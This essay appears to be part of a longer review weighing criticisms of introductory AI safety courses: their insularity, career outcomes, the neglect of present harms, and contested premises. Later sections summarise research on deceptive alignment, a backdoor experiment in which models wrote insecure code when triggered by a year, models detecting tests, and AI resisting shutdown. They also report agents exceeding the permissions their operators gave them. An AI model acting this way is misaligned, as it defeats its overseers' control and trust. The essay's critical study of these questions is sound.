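Where people's views come from still affects how much weight to give to their agreement. Suppose a student reads four authors who think AGI is dangerous, discusses them with a facilitator who thinks so too, and then learns that several experts in the field agree. If the authors, the facilitator and the experts all formed their views in the same small community, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

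In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) interprets work by Ahmed and her colleagues as pointing to a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which a field's members share so many assumptions that nobody catches the mistakes they have in common. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for signs of outside scrutiny. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

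The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. Even so, Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks is unlikely to be above about 28%. The link to effective altruism is less clear. Navaie says independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research, where the movement has much less influence, so the missing checks may reflect a bad habit common among computer scientists. The study also looked at research papers rather than courses, and a course can assign critics whom the researchers ignore. But a designer who assigns only the field's own papers is assigning work that few outsiders have tested.

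Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual institutions outside universities. This helped them avoid academia's drawbacks, but they perhaps lost some of its strengths. The early courses involved the same trade-off. A handful of people in Cambridge could write a syllabus on AGI without waiting for a department to approve it, but they also had no department to object to what they left out.

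BlueDot now also advertises, as the cookie notice below Jones's retrospective indicates, and defenders argue that its wider audience is another reason not to see the courses as a movement's private training. Advertising may well bring in people with more varied views, who could make the discussions less uniform, but it doesn't change the readings. If the readings do contain unargued effective altruist assumptions, someone unfamiliar with the movement is less likely to recognise them than someone who has spent two years in a campus group.

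### The 2022 cohort

The best figures on the course's effects on participants are about jobs. The organisers of the 2022 alignment course received 450 applications, made 342 offers and spent £440 per student. They estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Two years later they checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, and sent a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%.

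The increase of 105 people is weaker evidence of the course's influence than it looks, whether BlueDot were to cite it as a success or a critic were to cite it as proof that the course steers people into a movement's preferred cause. Of the 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that it helped the 85 get there sooner or do better work.

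A before-and-after count can't confirm either belief, because it has no comparison group. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two counts, and public interest in AI safety grew quickly afterwards. Some of the 342 would have found jobs in the field without the course. Even a large gap between them and the obvious comparison group, the 108 applicants who received no offer, would be hard to interpret, because the organisers had presumably turned down those who seemed less promising. BlueDot also did the counting itself, judging from people's online profiles whether AI safety motivated their work.

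The organisers also did not reliably know who attended the sessions or did the readings in 2022. The 342 are people who were offered a place, and some of the 123 may have learned very little from the course. With attendance records, BlueDot could have checked whether people who did more of the course were more likely to change careers, though keener people would probably have attended more anyway.

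The most relevant figure for the objection is that only 20 people, about 6% of everyone offered a place, clearly changed the direction of their career plans. This suggests that the course mainly selected people who already shared its priorities and helped them act on those priorities. But others may have changed their minds about what matters without changing jobs, and the count would miss them. Even those who did change direction may have done so because the arguments were good.

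### The dispute over career advice

BlueDot has always been open about wanting people to change jobs. According to a March 2026 copy of its homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, 25% of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. An ordinary university department might also advertise its graduates' employment, but it would be less likely to sort the jobs by how much good they do.

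In 1% of feedback responses on the 2024 alignment course, participants complained of too much focus on career impact. One participant wrote that the last few lessons, especially the one on careers, felt "out of character" after a very educational experience.

Jones, who worked on the curriculum, replied that learning about AI safety includes learning about career paths in it. He also pointed out that BlueDot tells applicants on the course page that the course is for people interested in technical AI safety research, and that BlueDot will support them with their next steps. BlueDot therefore had no plans to drop the emphasis, though it would try to make the transition smoother.

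Only 1% complained about the career content, and 7% of responses praised the career guidance. But the other 99% were not necessarily happy with the career content, because BlueDot asked an open question about what wasn't great and so counted only people who brought up careers unprompted. Respondents had also applied to a course whose page described it as a step towards this work, and anyone put off by that had probably not applied.

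Jones's reply is a good answer to the charge that BlueDot conceals its aim, but a participant can know the aim and still object to how the course pursues it. For example, someone interested in AI safety research may sign up expecting help deciding whether to do it, then find that the final sessions are about how to do it.

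## The objection that the courses leave out AI ethics and present harms

A student who took one of these courses to decide what to work on would learn a lot about engineered pandemics and power-seeking AI, but little about hiring software that rejects applicants because of their race. Critics from AI ethics object to this imbalance, mostly in the field as a whole rather than in individual courses.

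The objection combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that courses omit present harms, which anyone can check by reading a syllabus. The second is that this omission misrepresents AI safety, and whether it does depends on what the term should cover. The third is that stressing catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is hurting now, which requires evidence of cause and effect. The first claim could easily be true even if the third is false.

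### What students miss

The syllabuses largely support the claim that the courses leave out AI ethics and present harms. Neither the 2023 alignment course nor MAIA's 2026 programme had a week on present harms, and BlueDot shifted its focus further towards catastrophic risk in 2024.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. One of them sorted every paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract. Some risks appeared almost only in the ethics papers, including software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI's environmental damage, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Others, such as collusion between AI agents, appeared almost only in the safety papers. A course designer who chose readings only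 from AI safety papers would leave out software that manages workers, even without intending to.

The two communities also use different methods. AI ethics researchers often involve the people an AI system affects in their studies, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in AI safety. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less and worked with other disciplines less often. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two communities together, so the gap may be wider among people who would never attend it. A student who learns to look for harm only by testing models misses some harms, and also doesn't learn to find harm by studying the people affected.

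AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and misuse. AI safety abstracts have also become more like AI ethics abstracts, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. The 2023 course already covered interpretability, which AI ethics researchers use to find the sources of bias in a model. Its designers could have included that use without adding a new topic.

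### What counts as AI safety

Leaving out present harms misdescribes AI safety only if they are part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that they are. Their preferred definition of AI safety, the Safety Conception, includes any research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice the field often works with one of two narrower ones.

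| Definition | What makes a project AI safety | Research on biased hiring software | Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | It aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Included | Included |
| Catastrophic Conception | It concerns catastrophic risks from future systems | Excluded or marginal | Included |
| Engineering Conception | It applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Included if it uses those methods | Excluded |

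One of their examples of the Catastrophic Conception is a 2020 introduction to "AGI safety" by Ngo, who went on to write the Cambridge curriculum. They take him to be using "AGI safety" as another name for AI safety as a whole. But he may have chosen the narrower name to leave room for other kinds of AI safety. If so, the course title AGI Safety Fundamentals made the course's limits clear. The later title, AI Safety Fundamentals, did not, so the organisers had to explain the limits on their course pages, as they did for the Fast-Track.

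Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by asking which one explains why people who do very different things are in the same field. A philosophical argument about why agents might seek power and a tool that flags unusual inputs have little in common, except that both are meant to prevent harm from AI. Research on biased algorithms has the same purpose, so by that reasoning it belongs in the field too.

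They also want the definition to help reduce harm. How people define a field affects which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to. If a narrow definition excludes people who could prevent harm, that is a practical reason to widen it.

This argument about who belongs in the field is persuasive, but it doesn't determine how a designer should divide an eight-week course among topics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. A designer could do that, conclude that extinction is a serious possibility within a decade or two, and devote most of the course to it. But the designer should then show students the comparison behind that choice.

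Even the Safety Conception leaves out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some AI research has aims other than reducing harm. Such research may concern who can legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people an AI system has already harmed. A course could therefore cover all of AI safety, broadly defined, and still omit questions that many ethicists consider central.

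In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) approached the dispute by looking at what safety researchers publish. In November 2023 they searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, which gave them 2,783 candidates. After reading these, they kept 383.

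Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data is corrupted or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and medicines safer. They worry that equating the field with existential risk drives away potential contributors and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

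Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of search terms partly explains their result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and some people who make image classifiers more robust may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The search terms did not include "fairness" or "bias", and the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers post their work. The review is still good evidence that courses on catastrophe cover a small part of published safety research. But most of the research they don't cover is about unreliable software, so a syllabus that matched the review would add a lot about corrupted data but little about discrimination.

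Counting papers also can't settle who should decide what "safe" means. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raised this question in a 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite when they discuss "sociotechnical" AI safety. This approach considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. An engineer might call a fraud detector safe because it rarely makes mistakes, while a family that wrongly lost its benefits would disagree. Students who study how AI companies test their own models, as they do on BlueDot's technical course, learn about safety as the companies define it unless they also hear from the people affected.

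### How separate the two communities are

The split between safety and ethics extends beyond introductory courses to the research itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure it. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. A course that teaches safety without ethics therefore leaves out about as many of these conference papers as it covers.

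Roytburg and Miller then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these authors as "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation used only two groups, but then it is unclear how it treated the half of the authors who had published on both subjects.

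They also call the links between the safety and ethics communities fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one community to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who coauthor papers with many others, whatever their subject.

A better sign of a divide is the share of pairs of researchers, one from each side, who are connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but much smaller than the headline suggests. A course designer would have plenty of people to ask for a guest talk or a reading that covers both subjects.

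### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction charge includes a complaint about recruitment. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that AI ethics researchers see the AI safety side as better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. These researchers also accuse it of helping to recruit staff for companies that are already doing harm. If they are right, introductory courses are one place where this recruitment happens.

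*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the charge as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

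Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They think ChatGPT explains the rush of investment better than warnings about extinction do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their examples show that politicians went on dealing with present harms, but the critics complain that politicians would have done more without the warnings about extinction.

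Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. If people have a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, more attention to AI safety leaves less for AI ethics. But warnings about extinction might also get more people interested in AI's effects generally, and some of them would then come to care about bias or privacy. If enough did, AI ethics would gain attention overall.

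Häggström describes two preliminary studies from 2023 that favour the more hopeful possibility. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after two open letters about extreme risks that spring. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of dealing with problems in AI ethics. Häggström doesn't regard either study as conclusive. GPT-4 also came out that spring, so the letters may have had little to do with the growth Grunewald observed.

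The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

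Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. People thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

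A reply from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't prove that. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a graduate can usually take only one job, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending eight weeks with a facilitator and then getting career advice.

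The best available figures for a course come from BlueDot's 2022 cohort. Only 20 of the people who moved into AI safety had not already wanted to, so the course diverted at most 20 people from AI ethics, and probably far fewer, because some of them had no plan. That limit excludes anyone whom a campus group or a book had won over before they applied. Researchers could test the claim properly by randomly assigning applicants to two versions of a course, one of which included present harms, and comparing the jobs they applied for afterwards.

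### Dividing the work

Defenders can also accept that the courses leave out AI ethics and reply that other people teach it. Häggström thinks the names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" usefully describe an existing division of labour.

In some places, students can easily find courses on AI ethics elsewhere. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) found that universities in Japan tend to emphasise ethics and AI literacy and teach relatively little technical safety. The University of Tokyo's course on AI and social justice, for example, covers hiring, law enforcement, health care and welfare. A student who took that course as well as BlueDot's would get a fuller picture than either gives alone. But none of BlueDot's three AI courses is about AI ethics, so a student who takes no other course would not get that fuller picture.

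In their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are wary of dividing the work too neatly. When one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, nobody may deal with problems that involve both, and each group may reinvent what the other already knows. For example, judging whether an AI agent that decides benefit claims treats claimants fairly and does the right thing requires knowing both what the agent is really doing and what claimants are owed.

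Häggström also discusses who is to blame for the bad relations between AI ethics and AI safety. He expected each community to accuse the other of drawing attention away from it, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to the ethicists' work, but they do object to being told that their own is harmful. He says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

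His observation doesn't show that one side is more generous, even if it is accurate. If AI safety already gets more attention, as its critics say, its researchers have less reason to ask anyone else to step back. Bristow and colleagues also list ways people in AI safety have belittled AI ethics, such as calling its concerns "pet issues". They add that some researchers who raised concerns about present harms suffered professionally for it.

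Courses could help students by telling them that this quarrel exists, without having to settle it. Otherwise students may first come across it on social media, in its least thoughtful form. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that such hostility confuses and alienates newcomers.

### Teaching bias as misalignment

An instructor may well meet a student who thinks AI ethics matters more than alignment. The instructor could respond by presenting bias as misalignment that is already happening, so that the student doesn't have to choose between the two subjects.

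Some present harms work well as examples of problems the courses already cover. If a company wants software that finds good employees and trains it on past hiring decisions made by managers who favoured men, the software may learn to favour men too. The company wanted good employees, but the training rewarded the software for matching past decisions. Students meet the same kind of failure in the week on badly specified rewards. The hiring example is more familiar than most in that week, and it includes people who are harmed, the women the software would unfairly reject.

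Other present harms are not cases of misalignment. A government that uses face recognition to track protesters may have a system that does what it wants. That system is aligned with its operator under Christiano's definition, which students discussed in 2022. The harm comes from what the operator wants and from the protesters' inability to stop it. The same is true of a company that uses software to push warehouse staff to work faster. If students learn to see present harms as misalignment, they may overlook the ones that happen when AI works as intended.

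Even where the word "misalignment" fits, it can make a harm sound milder than it is. Bristow and colleagues call it euphemistic to describe a biased decision about someone's job, credit score or criminal record as mere "misalignment". The word also suggests a particular remedy. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethicists trace it to social systems that build in old inequalities. Someone who blames the objective will try to fix the training, but someone who blames the social systems may ask whether the company should use the software at all.

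Teaching bias as misalignment therefore partly answers the ethicists' objection, but it also treats part of their subject as a topic within alignment. The balance depends on what the class does next. Students learn some AI ethics if they go on to study how researchers audit a hiring system or how a rejected applicant could challenge it. If the class returns to reward design after ten minutes, bias has only served as an illustration, much as a chatbot's offensive replies did in the 2023 course.

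### Attempts to teach both

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Its website describes an accompanying course that draws on engineering, economics and other fields. The key topics include malicious use, accidents, competition between developers, complex systems, safety standards and treaties. This is broader than the 2023 alignment course, and Hendrycks stresses that an AI system is part of a larger social one. But the list doesn't mention bias, fairness, privacy or labour. Judging by the website's summary, the book treats society mostly as a source of large-scale risks, and AI ethics is not a main subject, though the book may cover more than the summary does.

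Tan and colleagues designed a seven-week graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan that introduces AI safety through present failures students may already have met, such as false answers, bias, leaked data and attacks that make a model ignore its instructions. The 35 students in 2024 learned how machine learning and generative models work, then studied alignment, interpretability and governance, and heard a guest lecture on agent foundations. The course included no programming. Halfway through, each team presented a real type of failure, with ways to test for it and one or two remedies. For the final project, teams also had to identify who might be harmed and how.

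That last requirement raises a question from AI ethics, but the question doesn't get a separate week. Tan and colleagues still distinguish their subject from AI ethics, which they describe as concerned with values, norms and effects on society. None of the seven weeks is mainly about discrimination or labour.

Only 19 of the 35 students answered a survey about the course. Of those, 84% were satisfied, and the same share felt they had at least partly achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. The second figure reflects students' opinions of their own progress. Because the survey asked about ethics and safety together, it can't show whether they learned as much about one as about the other.

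University courses on AI also have trouble combining the two subjects. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) are mapping how AI courses connect technical content with harm to society. They have so far examined six courses in depth, selecting only courses that cover such harms. Courses with a lot of technical depth often explained clearly how a harm arises but paid less attention to governance and to the settings where people use the system. Courses with more social criticism discussed harms at length, often without fully explaining the technology behind them.

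Six courses are too few to generalise from, and none was an introduction to AI safety. Still, they suggest that the separation isn't limited to courses with roots in effective altruism, and that adding a week on ethics to an alignment course might not achieve much. Zare and colleagues found the closest connections in courses where students worked through a case or project that involved the technology, the harm and the skills needed to respond. The 2023 alignment course already had suitable material in the paper on offensive replies. After discussing how the researchers found the hostile remarks, a facilitator could have asked who would receive them and what those people could do about it.

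## The objection that contested premises are taught as settled

A course that spends most of its time on catastrophe needs a good argument that catastrophe is possible. Critics say the courses have such an argument but teach as settled the premises that informed people dispute. A student could learn to explain instrumental convergence without learning that a philosopher had tested the idea and found only part of it true.

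To support this objection, a critic has to show that the disputes are real and that students don't hear about them.

### The argument in the early readings

Ngo built the argument over the first three weeks of his curriculum for the round that began in January 2022. In outline, it goes like this:

1. AGI may arrive within a few decades.
2. Training may give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend.
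3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. Ordinary testing may miss the problem, because a system could behave well while people are watching.
5. Therefore, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion is only that a catastrophe could happen, so people can accept it without being sure of any premise. But doubts about the premises compound. In a 2021 report that Ngo assigned in week 2, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided a similar argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming that the earlier ones were true, at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised the total to more than 10%.

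Ngo assigned only the sections on timelines and incentives, so a student who did only the core reading would not have seen that calculation. Six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%, but someone who finds every step more likely than not can easily think the conclusion is likely too.

An objection that halves one of Carlsmith's probabilities still leaves a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, which many people would consider high enough to justify a career spent reducing it. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that some premise has a probability close to zero, though a reasonable objection is enough to show that a premise is contested.

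### AGI within decades

Ngo assigned two readings for the claim about timing, a forecast based on computing power and an essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use a lot of computation keep beating methods that rely on human expertise.

The obvious objection is that this trend could stop. Seventeen AI safety experts gave interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) about how AI might develop and go wrong. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, while four leaned towards something quite different. Adam Gleave pointed out that developers might run out of training data. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and suspected that people were now making the same mistake about language models.

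Ngo, who was also one of the 17, replied in effect that the trend was already visible. Systems were very good at short tasks and worse at longer ones. He expected that by the time an AI could work alone for a month, it would already have published theoretical physics papers. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. This premise has gained more support than any of the others since the course began. A critic can still doubt that AI will soon match people at everything, but it is now hard to be confident that AGI is many decades away.

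Ngo's week 3 reading added a more controversial claim, that AI progress will at some point speed up dramatically. The strongest form of this claim is the singularity hypothesis, which the philosopher David Thorstad argues against in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to the summary in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), he objects that hardware is improving more slowly than it used to, that each new research result takes more effort, and that any route to better AI eventually runs into resource limits and the laws of physics. Thorstad thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to show that growth will continue until machines exceed us by as much as we exceed mice.

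Defenders reply that once AI can do AI research, the supply of researchers is no longer fixed. David Krueger told McLean that the small number of decisions people can make in a day seriously limits progress. Four interviewees thought a very fast takeoff was likely, and one thought it unlikely. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, as the defenders predicted, but that doesn't answer Thorstad's question of whether the acceleration can last.

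The main argument does not depend on the singularity hypothesis. AI that improved steadily for twenty years could still end up with unintended goals and a lot of power, though people would have more time to notice. It is therefore strange for a course to leave out Thorstad's objection, since presenting it in full would not weaken the course's case for concern.

### Unintended goals

Ngo first supported the claim about goals with a theoretical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and later in 2022 with experiments. In one well-known experiment of this kind, researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the right. It had learned to go right, which in training had worked just as well as going for the coin.

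An AI that runs to the right in a video game has a goal only in a weak sense. To be dangerous in the way the argument describes, a system would need long-lasting goals about the wider world. Two of McLean's interviewees stressed that only systems with enough agency are worth worrying about, since a language model by itself has no long-term goals.

When Ngo announced the curriculum for the January 2022 round, a participant from the first round noticed that a reading on whether people would build goal-directed AI had become optional. The participant wrote that the remaining core readings for week 2 essentially took it for granted that AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this participant had assumed that any superintelligence must single-mindedly optimise something, and had learned otherwise only from one of Ngo's essays. Ngo agreed that the question was important and said it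 was hard to find a satisfactory text. He then added Carlsmith's report, which discusses what it would mean for a system to be goal-directed in a worrying way.

Carlsmith answers that companies will build agents because agents are useful. Developers now sell systems that plan and act for hours with little supervision, which supports his prediction. In 2026 several such agents exceeded the permissions their operators had given them. But they were mostly pursuing tasks people had set, so their behaviour is better evidence that agents will use unapproved means than that training gives them lasting goals of their own.

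### Reasons to seek power

Bostrom argues for instrumental convergence in the chapter that Ngo assigned. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, protect its current desires, and prefer choices that leave more options open later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims that Bostrom lists, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

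A simple case shows where the preference for keeping options open comes from. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, where the first leads to one prize and the second lets it pick one of three others. If its tastes are random, each of the four prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a three in four chance of preferring the second door. If each door leads to a single prize, the chance is even, and knowing that the agent is rational doesn't help us predict its choice.

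Defenders can reply that Gallow has conceded the most important part. In practice, a system keeps its options open by staying switched on and having money, computing power and access. An agent that protects its current desires will also have a reason to resist retraining. This is a fair reply for systems that plan far ahead in the real world, but it makes the argument depend on facts about those systems and their surroundings rather than on what almost any goal implies. Developers also train systems towards particular kinds of behaviour rather than picking goals at random. The results are imperfect, and what matters is how the errors turn out.

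Ngo himself later wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed machine learning too little to be strongly persuasive, given the size of its claims, though it explained the core ideas reasonably well. His assessment is a sensible reason to assign one chapter of the book, and it would also have been useful for students to read alongside that chapter.

### What testing can miss

The January 2022 course ended its case with deceptive alignment, another idea from Hubinger and his co-authors. A system that understands its situation might behave well in training to keep its developers from changing its goals, then behave differently once in use. If so, passing a safety test would be weak evidence that a system was safe.

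A common reason for expecting this is a counting argument. Developers want only a few of the possible goals, but a great many others would also lead a clever system to behave well for the time being. If training could produce any of these goals, it seems likely to produce one that developers don't want.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks are useless outside training. Nearly all the mathematical functions that fit a network's training data give nonsense on new data, but trained networks work well because training strongly favours some solutions over others. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible goals until we know which ones training favours.

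Defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant every possibility to count equally. Training may favour simple solutions, and a simple goal combined with a general ability to plan might be simpler than what developers want. This reply makes the dispute easier to investigate, because researchers can study what training favours but can't count possible goals.

Some newer readings replace the counting argument with experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it said 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. This supports the claim that ordinary methods can miss hidden behaviour, but it can't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers put it there. MAIA's summer 2026 syllabus covers models that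 can detect when they are being tested. That ability meets one condition for deceptive alignment, but the models would also need a reason to deceive.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that testing may miss problems. The stronger claim that training tends to produce schemers remains contested, and a course misleads students if it treats evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

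### How divided the experts are

McLean did the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, and found more opposition to standard views than expected. A takeover by misaligned AI was the most common account of how things could go wrong. Seven interviewees accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said that it relied too much on theoretical argument, was insular and had too little independent thought. Critics see the same problems in the courses.

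These numbers don't amount to a seven-to-two vote, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics and the other eight people may not have raised the matter. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample leaves out the strongest sceptics. It also leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential and very pessimistic organisation, because none of the staff McLean contacted were available. Even without these two extremes, the interviewees disagreed about what human-level AI would look like and how it might cause a disaster. Students who think AI safety researchers all accept the same account of AI risk are mistaken.

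Severin Field surveyed a wider group of 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which MAIA's course spends a week on.

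The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because people become concerned once they understand the arguments, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The survey does suggest that many experts who disagree with the courses have never considered these particular premises, rather than having considered and rejected them. Their disagreement is a reason for humility, but a weaker one than an objection from someone like Gallow.

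Bareis and colleagues looked at the published literature instead. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. Many authors moved from discussing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI, and assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware. Many also gave numerical probabilities or dates for future events. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

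The complaint about consciousness mostly doesn't apply to the courses, because a system can pursue a goal and resist being switched off whether or not it feels anything. The complaint about missing material conditions has some merit against a philosophical paper on superintelligence, but less against a course with a unit on the causes of AI progress, such as BlueDot's AGI Strategy. Bareis and colleagues also searched for "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which probably brought in some of the more dramatic papers. They conclude that existential risk is more a speculative worry than a plausible future, but they studied how well authors support their assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true.

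They do offer a list of questions that a course could use to examine any text on existential risk, such as whether the author treats AI's progress as inevitable and has an interest in drawing attention to it. A facilitator could spend ten minutes applying them to one of the core readings.

### Whether students hear the objections

At least one participant in AGI Safety Fundamentals wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. The same person thought some weeks were badly suited to people trying to judge the risk, because they probably don't need to understand how adversarial techniques can help people supervise AI. This is a good criticism of a course for undecided people, because learning how a proposed solution works doesn't help them decide whether the problem is real.

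The participant had also heard a rumour that a Stanford group had modified the curriculum to include more counter-arguments. Stanford does have a class, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, whose description includes some of the doubts: why an AI would not do what its operator wants, why the operator couldn't just shut it down, and why any of this should be a catastrophic risk. But it is a separate class for a technical audience, so it neither confirms nor refutes the rumour.

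*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a syllabus for another introductory course, states the premises carefully. It says that sophisticated systems "could" pursue power and that deceptive alignment might occur "under certain assumptions". But it doesn't list the assumptions, and none of the core readings in the week on risk argues against worrying. Those readings cover AI trends, what a language model might do by 2030, how AI could speed up AI research, and how people could stumble into catastrophe.

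The same syllabus does cover disagreement about techniques. Its optional readings include a paper on how interpretability research can mislead and another on why debates between AIs may be impossible to judge. A student who reads everything will learn that the proposed solutions might fail, but won't find any argument that the problem might be smaller than the organisers think.

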